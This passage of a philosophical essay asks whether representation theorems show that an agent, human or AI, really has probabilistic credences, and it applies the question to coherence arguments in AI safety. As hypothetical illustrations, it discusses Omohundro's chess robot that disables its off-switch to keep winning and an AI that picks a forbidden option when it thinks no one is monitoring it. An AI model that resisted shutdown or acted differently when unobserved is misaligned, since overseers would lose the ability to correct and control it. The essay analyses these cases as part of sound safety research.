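They rank all sixteen events made from these possibilities in the same order. Now both learn that either the third or the fourth is true. The first person's credence in "the second or the fourth" stays at 0.80, because 0.72/0.90 = 0.80. The other person's rises from 0.79 to about 0.798. So the first person treats the evidence as irrelevant to "the second or the fourth", while the other treats it as slight support. A comparativist could distinguish these two people by adding judgments of irrelevance to the basic facts about belief, but that wouldn't distinguish the two who had opinions only about rain.

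Neth replies that when the set of events is poor, the comparative beliefs still exist, though no single probability function represents them. Elliott instead measures the sizes of degrees of belief by how belief trades off against desire. If someone is twice as confident of rain as of a late train, then winning a prize rather than nothing if it rains adds twice as much to the value of her prospects as winning it if the train is late. This explains the two bettors without a ten-sided die. But measuring credences this way requires outcomes with finely graded values, and Neth objects that a simple creature might distinguish only good from bad and still have degrees of belief. Each method therefore needs a rich set of either events or outcomes.

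Comparisons between people are a further difficulty for the comparativist. The ten-sided die seems to show that one bettor is more confident of rain than the other, but only if both are equally confident of a roll of six or less. Stefánsson has argued that comparativism can explain such comparisons. Elliott (2022) replies in *What Is ‘Real’ in Interpersonal Comparisons of Confidence* that Stefánsson's explanation is inadequate and that comparativists probably can't provide a better one.

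### A test for saying the same thing

Elliott's own proposal starts from the measurement of length. A 2-metre plank and a 3-metre plank laid end to end measure 5 metres. One could also measure length on a scale where n metres becomes 2 to the power n. The planks then measure 4 and 8 separately, and 4 × 8 = 32 together. The new scale describes the same planks but combines their lengths by multiplication instead of addition.

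If we change the scale for a quantity, we also have to change the laws that use it. According to Hooke's law, the force needed to stretch a spring is its stiffness times the distance stretched. For an unstretched spring, that distance is 0 in metres but 1 on the multiplicative scale. Putting 1 into the original formula would give the false result that keeping the spring at its natural length takes force. Likewise, anyone who uses Maurice's numbers also has to use his rule.

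In *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Elliott proposes a test for whether two theories really differ. Expected utility theory describes an agent with two independent components, her credences and her utilities, and any probability function can be paired with any utility function. Another theory is equivalent to it if one can translate each component separately, value by value, without changing any agent's preferences. The translation has to work for all combinations of credences and utilities, so matching one person's preferences isn't enough.

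Maurice's description, which replaces every probability p with 9p + 1 and leaves the utilities alone, passes. A multiplicative description, which replaces p with m = 10 to the power p, also passes. An impossible event gets 1 and a certain one gets 10. If two events can't both happen, the value for one or the other happening is the product of their values. The combination rule raises each state's m to the power of the utility of the outcome in that state, then multiplies the results.

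For the walker with a probability of 0.3 for rain, m is about 2.0 for rain and 5.0 for a dry day. Taking the umbrella scores 10 to the power 4.6, or about 39,800, and leaving it scores 10 to the power 7, or ten million. The exponents are Leonard's expected utilities, so the ranking of the acts can't change.

Any one-to-one translation of the probabilities works, as long as the rule changes to match. Meacham and Weisberg's f also works, if infinity is allowed as a value. So does a scale of doubt that records 1 − p, although it gives likelier events lower numbers. Zynda's instruction to keep only what all the measures share would then discard even the order of events by likelihood, because of a harmless scale. Elliott thinks the instruction is mistaken, since the same fact about credences may appear as a sum on one scale and a product on another.

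On this account Leonard and Maurice have the same credences, and Maurice is no counterexample to probabilism. Elliott holds that credences exist independently of preferences and help to cause them, whereas a weak realist would reduce beliefs to preferences. But he doesn't require that anyone's brain literally multiply and add, so two people whose brains calculate differently could still have the same credences. A strong realist who cares how the brain calculates may think that this test leaves out a real difference, such as the one between Zynda's two belief modules. If so, the difference lies in how the two men work out their preferences, and it's no longer clear that it makes one of them less of a probabilist.

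### A rival with an attitude to risk

A different rival fails the test. Suppose a woman is indifferent between a sure 3.6 units of utility and a bet that pays 10 units if it rains and 0 otherwise. If she maximises expected utility, her credence in rain is 0.36. But perhaps her credence is 0.6 and she is cautious, so she squares it before multiplying by the prize. Her credence in no rain is then 0.8, which she squares to 0.64, so her credences add up to 1.4 while their squares add up to 1.

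Economists and philosophers have developed theories of this kind, in which a separate function represents the agent's attitude to risk. For an act with several outcomes, the rule starts with the utility of the worst and adds each further gain, weighted by the square of her credence that she will get at least that much. Because the squares of her credences are probabilities, the result equals the act's expected utility under those probabilities, so she ranks every act as an expected utility maximiser would.

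*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* counts this as a different psychology on the standard reading, because the agent has substantial caution and the expected utility maximiser has none. Even if her confidence and caution together make up her credence in the simpler theory, that theory's 0.36 corresponds to both combined, so 0.6 still isn't another way of writing it.

Squaring could also be a mere change of notation, if 0.6 were just someone's number for a probability of 0.36. It is more than that if her caution is a separate trait, which she might have had more or less of while being just as confident of rain. For a realist who believes in such traits, this rival is more damaging to the Reality Condition than Maurice is. She has the preferences of an expected utility maximiser but credences that break the laws of probability, and the realist can't dismiss this as a change of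 scale.

### When the state changes what an outcome is worth

Another rival keeps the laws of probability and changes the utilities. An ice cream may be worth more on a hot day than on a cold one, so its utility depends on the state as well as the outcome. If a theory allows this, one can change the probabilities and adjust the utilities to compensate.

Suppose the walker now gives rain and a dry day a probability of 0.5 each. We can instead describe her as having probabilities of 0.8 for rain and 0.2 for a dry day, and her preferences stay the same if we multiply each utility by the old probability of its state divided by the new one. The factor is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for rain and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for a dry day.

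| Act | Description | Rain | Dry day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | Original | 0.5 × 6 | 0.5 × 4 | 5 |
| Take the umbrella | Rival | 0.8 × 3.75 | 0.2 × 10 | 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | Original | 0.5 × 0 | 0.5 × 10 | 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | Rival | 0.8 × 0 | 0.2 × 25 | 5 |

She is indifferent on both descriptions, and they agree on the total for every other act, because the new probability cancels. But on one description she thinks rain is as likely as a dry day, and on the other she thinks it is four times as likely. The method can also reverse which of the two she thinks more likely. With her earlier credence of 0.3 in rain, factors of 0.375 for rain and 3.5 for a dry day would fit the same preferences to a credence of 0.8.

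So the two descriptions don't even share the order of confidence that Zynda wanted to keep, though both use probability functions. Savage's theorem picks out only one of them because it covers only utilities that stay the same from state to state.

In *State-dependent utilities* (2016, first published in 1990), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane trace the problem to which acts a description treats as constant in value. On the original description, an act that yields 10 in any weather is constant. On the rival description, that act is worth 6.25 in the rain and 25 on a dry day. An act that yields 16 in the rain and 4 on a dry day varies in value on the original description, but is worth 10 in either weather on the rival one. The walker's preferences fit both descriptions, so they can't show which acts really have a constant value for her.

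The two descriptions are really different by Elliott's test. The translation would have to turn a utility of 10 into 6.25 in one state and 25 in the other, so no single rule for converting utilities will work. At most one of the descriptions is therefore true of the walker. Her preferences among ordinary acts don't determine which, so the rival could still be true. This uncertainty doesn't threaten probabilism, since her credences are probabilities either way, but it undermines the claim that one can read her actual credences off her preferences.

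More preferences can help, if they are of a new kind. Schervish and colleagues prove that a unique state-dependent utility can be found by adding hypothetical acts, in which a separate experiment determines both the prize and the state. One could then ask the walker whether she would rather have a prize with rain or the same prize with a dry day. If the prize has utility 10 on the original description, she should be indifferent on that description but prefer the dry day on the rival. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler and colleagues, 1983) uses a similar idea, and requires her actual preferences to be consistent with those she would have under a hypothetical probability distribution over the states. Both methods go beyond the choices Savage considered, in which she could not choose the weather, and rely on what she would prefer in situations she may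 never face.

### Measuring belief with a model one already accepts

In *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, Elliott (2021) argues that people's choices leave their beliefs and desires radically underdetermined, and that theorems like Savage's give no good reason to think otherwise. In his 2024 book, he grants that no such theorem has ever proved that an agent really has the credences it assigns to her, but he thinks the theorems have a different use. A physicist who already accepts that momentum depends on mass and velocity can use that relationship to explain how to measure all three. Similarly, someone who already accepts that people act on their beliefs and desires roughly as expected utility theory describes can use a theorem to explain what the numbers for belief mean.

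Elliott adds that one could do the same with another model if expected utility theory turned out to be wrong, and there are similar theorems for theories that include attitudes to risk. The credence one measures then depends on the model. For the cautious woman it is 0.36 or 0.6, and one can't tell from her choices which model is right.

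## What does the objection show about arguments that advanced AI must maximise expected utility?

Some AI safety researchers use representation theorems to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. Their reasoning, known as the coherence argument, has three parts:

- *Avoiding losses.* A sufficiently capable AI system won't have preferences that lead it to throw away things it values.
- *Describability.* Preferences that avoid such losses satisfy the axioms, so one can describe the system as maximising expected utility.
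- *Attribution.* The system therefore has credences and utilities inside it, which explain what it does and predict what it will do next.

Zynda's objection applies only to the step from saying that an agent can be described as maximising expected utility to saying that it actually does so. His paper is about people's beliefs, so applying the objection to AI is an inference, but the example of Leonard and Maurice doesn't depend on their being human.

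### Losing money to oneself

Steve Omohundro (2009) gave an early version of the argument in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk from March 2008. He described an agent that prefers being in Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, using up time and energy without improving its position. Competitors have a reason to find and exploit weaknesses like this. A system that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove even the weaknesses that nobody is exploiting yet, and Omohundro concluded that in the limit it would behave as an expected utility maximiser. He thought that even a chess-playing robot of this kind would resist being switched off, because it couldn't win games while it was off.

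Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, extends the idea to risky choices, using a simpler version of Allais's gambles. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, yet prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. Suppose such a person gets nothing if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, she gets the sure million or the 90 per cent gamble, depending on a switch that starts at the sure million. Before the toss, she has a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and would rather have a 45 per cent chance of $5 million, so she pays a penny to move the switch. If the coin lands tails, she now prefers the sure million and pays another penny to move the switch back. She would have been two cents better off if she had left it alone.

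Both arguments concern the agent's behaviour, not its internal workings, and Yudkowsky says so. He imagines a hospital administrator, Robert, who wants to save as many lives as he can on a fixed budget. If Robert wastes nothing, his choices will fit some constant price per life. But if he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, and no options fall in between, his choices fit a price of $510,000 and a price of $590,000 equally well. He may never have thought of a price at all. Arbital's earlier essay, *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, likewise predicts only that humans won't be able to point in advance to any large inconsistency in a highly optimised agent's behaviour.

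Omohundro went further and expected such a system to represent its utility function explicitly and protect it, because otherwise a change to its software might turn a book-loving agent into a book-burning one. This argument for attribution rests on what a self-modifying system would need, not on the theorem. It is a reasonable argument for expecting some internal record of the system's goals. But a system could make its successors choose as it does by passing on Maurice's believabilities and Maurice's rule, so the argument doesn't show what form its beliefs would take.

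### What has to add up to 1

Yudkowsky also argues that an agent's probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 60 per cent to heads and 70 per cent to tails. She is offered 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple. She values the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so she accepts and loses 0.2 apples however the coin lands. Yudkowsky points out that he is relying on an earlier result, that agents who avoid such losses must multiply utilities by weights of some kind. He calls these weights probabilities.

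The example works only against someone who multiplies utilities by her credences. Maurice's believabilities for heads and tails add up to 11, but he refuses the offer because he accepts only the bets that Leonard would. The cautious woman with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.8 in no rain would refuse a similar offer about the weather, because her rule values a guaranteed 0.8 apples at 0.8. Expected utility with weights that add up to 1 can describe both people's choices, even though their degrees of belief don't add up to 1.

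Yudkowsky could reply that he means only such a weight by "probability". His conclusion would then be easier to defend, but it would be a conclusion about choices. It would leave open whether the weight matches the confidence that a system would report if asked, or the state that changes when the system receives new evidence.

Many versions of the coherence argument use a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences between lotteries. Thornley (2023) notes in *There are no coherence theorems* that this theorem takes the agent's probabilities as given, whereas Savage constructed them from preferences. Bales (2023) sets out the argument this way in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* and acknowledges that attributing credences to an AI system is a substantial assumption. Because these versions assume credences rather than derive them, Zynda's question arises before anyone applies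 the theorem.

### Will AI satisfy the axioms?

Zynda's agents satisfy every axiom, but Thornley doubts that advanced AI systems will. He focuses on completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference, her ranking has a gap, and she can't be an expected utility maximiser. She could then lose the dollar by swapping the egg and the dollar for the album, and the album for the egg alone. Thornley replies that she can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down, so she would refuse the second swap. This policy never makes her act against a preference, and he argues that it protects her from every losing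 series of trades of this kind.

Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model what a system does. This has some merit, since an observer who sees the woman keep the album could attribute her choice to a preference for the album. His doubts concern continuity, the axiom that rules out refusing a risk no matter how small it becomes. An AI system designed to promote wellbeing might assign infinite disvalue to infinite suffering, and so give up a fixed amount to avoid any chance of it. That may be unwise, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, and Bales knows of no argument that violating continuity leads to one.

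Bales also doubts that competent systems will avoid every possible loss. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, yet companies survive in fiercely competitive markets. Perfect consistency takes a lot of computation, which a system might better use to learn how the stock market works. He therefore expects pressure for competence to push AI systems towards approximating expected utility maximisers, especially in situations they often meet. The argument seems to support no more than this, but Zynda's question still arises for systems that only approximate expected utility maximisers.

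### Does any behaviour fit?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Bales illustrates the point with an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Its preferences look circular, but perhaps it wanted a banana at first, then a carrot and finally an apple. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace gives the similar example of a traveller who pays an airline, ends up back at home and is untroubled by the suggestion that the airline has exploited her. If utilities can depend on the whole history of events, we can't predict anything about what an AI system will do just from knowing that it will maximise expected utility.

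*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's reasoning is technically sound, but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and pursuing goals. Bales's remedy is to restrict which utility functions one may attribute to a system. One might do this by studying how developers train current models, or by arguing that successful agents tend to have simple goals. But one then needs to know a good deal about an AI system's goals before the theorem is useful.

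Restricting the utilities doesn't help against Zynda, because Maurice has the same utilities as Leonard. Bales adds in a note that one would have to restrict the probabilities too, perhaps by assuming that an AI system's credences roughly match its evidence. Maurice also passes this test, once one knows his scale. The cautious woman fails it, since no evidence could make rain 60 per cent likely and no rain 80 per cent likely, but the assumption about evidence is then enough to exclude her without the theorem.

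### When the choices are enough

How much this matters depends on what one wants to predict. Suppose Omohundro's chess robot would win 100 more games if left running and none if switched off, and it assigns a probability of 0.1 to being switched off. Disabling the switch would use up the time it needs to win five of those games, but it would be certain to win the other 95. A robot that reasons like Leonard compares 0.9 × 100 = 90 expected wins with 95 and disables the switch. One that reasons like Maurice scores both options nine times as high, so it makes the same choice.

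Anyone worried about the switch can therefore ignore the difference between the two robots. The worry still depends on the robot valuing further wins in this way, and evidence about the robot has to show that it does. But if the coherence argument and that evidence together establish how a system will choose, Zynda's objection doesn't make the system any less dangerous.

Bales says that for predicting what a system will do, it doesn't matter whether the system calculates expected utilities or only behaves as if it did. That is right while the system stays the same and we know its whole ranking of acts, but developers retrain their systems, and then the difference can matter. Suppose an AI system is indifferent between a safe option worth 3.6 and a forbidden one worth 10 if nobody is monitoring it and 0 otherwise. Its choices fit two descriptions. It might have a credence of 0.36 that nobody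 is monitoring it, and no particular caution. Or it might, like the cautious woman, have a credence of 0.6 and a habit of squaring credences before using them.

Suppose further training removes the caution but leaves the credence unchanged, and the safe option is worth 5. A system with a credence of 0.36 values the forbidden option at 3.6, so it chooses the safe one. A system with a credence of 0.6 values the forbidden option at 6, so it chooses that instead. No record of choices made before the retraining, however long, would have shown which option the system would choose afterwards.

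A developer who wants to correct a system's mistaken belief faces the same problem. She needs to know which internal state encodes the belief and how the system uses it, or she may produce something like Zynda's system with the wrong belief module, which preferred the worse of two acts. Goals are no easier to infer from choices, since the same choices can fit different values if utilities vary with the state of the world. Defining a system's credences as whatever numbers the theorem assigns wouldn't help anyone predict what retraining will do, as Meacham and Weisberg's dilemma suggests.

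### Stated confidence and bets in language models

Researchers can ask a language model how confident it is as well as watch what it chooses. Savage's theorem leaves out the first kind of evidence. If the model's reports and choices agree, it's more plausible that the same state underlies both.

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) compared the confidence that models expressed in debates with their private written reasoning, and found that the two often disagreed. Across 480 assessments, only 40 to 50 per cent of the private reasoning contained an explicit number. Where it did, the mismatch was 17.6 per cent in standard debates between copies of a model, and 20.4 per cent when the models' bets were public. In some cases a model wrote that it was betting strategically rather than according to its actual confidence. Inferring a credence from a bet assumes that the bettor is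 only trying to win money, which was sometimes false in these debates.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) discusses a model that gives an event a 60 per cent chance but rejects a bet on it at 2:1 odds. The expected winnings are 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 per unit staked, so rejecting the bet looks inconsistent for a model that maximises expected winnings. The study found that such apparent inconsistencies were much rarer in the most capable models.

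Its finding about weaker models is closer to Zynda's example. These models' answers to differently framed questions could sometimes be read as reports of a single hidden quantity, but on numerical scales that didn't match one another or the instructions. Such a model may have one degree of confidence and several ways of expressing it, much as 0.3 and 3.7 may express the same confidence in rain. A model may also refuse the bet because it is cautious. An agent that cubes its credences would give the 60 per cent event a weight of only 0.216, and would reject the bet because the bet is worth taking only if that weight is above one third. So the bet tests the stated 60 per cent only if one already has a view about the model's combination rule.

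*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other. The experimenters asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, 14 questions about each of 100 stock-days, and calculated the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. The average profit was 0.002067 per unit staked, or about 21 cents for every $100. It was at least 0.1 per cent on 48 of the stock-days, and at least 1 per cent on six. Rounding could account for at most 0.005 per cent. Inconsistency varied across the 15 models the study compared.

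These are small but real inconsistencies in what the model reports. They would cost it money only if it bought and sold at the prices its forecasts imply, as an expected utility maximiser who values every dollar equally would. A forecaster who answered on Maurice's scale would give 5.5 to each side of a coin. The calculation would show an enormous profit for a trader, though no trader could profit from Maurice's actual bets. A model with consistent forecasts might also ignore them when it acts.

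### Opening the system

Zynda remarked in a footnote that if strong realism were true, one could open the system and look. This is hardly practical with people. The developers of an AI system can read every number in its network, change some of them and run it again, but they can't easily tell what most of the numbers do.

An experimenter could look for an internal quantity that rises and falls with a model's stated confidence, then alter it and see whether the model's bets change to match. If they did, she would have evidence that one state helps produce both the stated confidence and the bets, which she could not get from a list of choices. The same method might distinguish the two systems that are inclined towards the forbidden option. Reducing a system's caution should change its bets but not its stated probability of monitoring, whereas altering its credence should change both.

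Such an experiment wouldn't show that the quantity is "really" a number between 0 and 1, because a decoder built to output values on that scale will do so for Maurice as well as for Leonard. By Edward Elliott's test this hardly matters, since the scale makes no difference to the belief. The experimenter needs to find out how the state responds to evidence and how the system uses that state.

A developer also has to decide whose beliefs to measure. In a further experiment, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* let a model reason, then branched it into separate instances and compared their stated beliefs. The beliefs changed meaningfully as the model reasoned. An agent partway through a task may therefore have different beliefs from the model that started it, so if the developer measures the model's credences before the task, she may not learn what the agent believes when it chooses.
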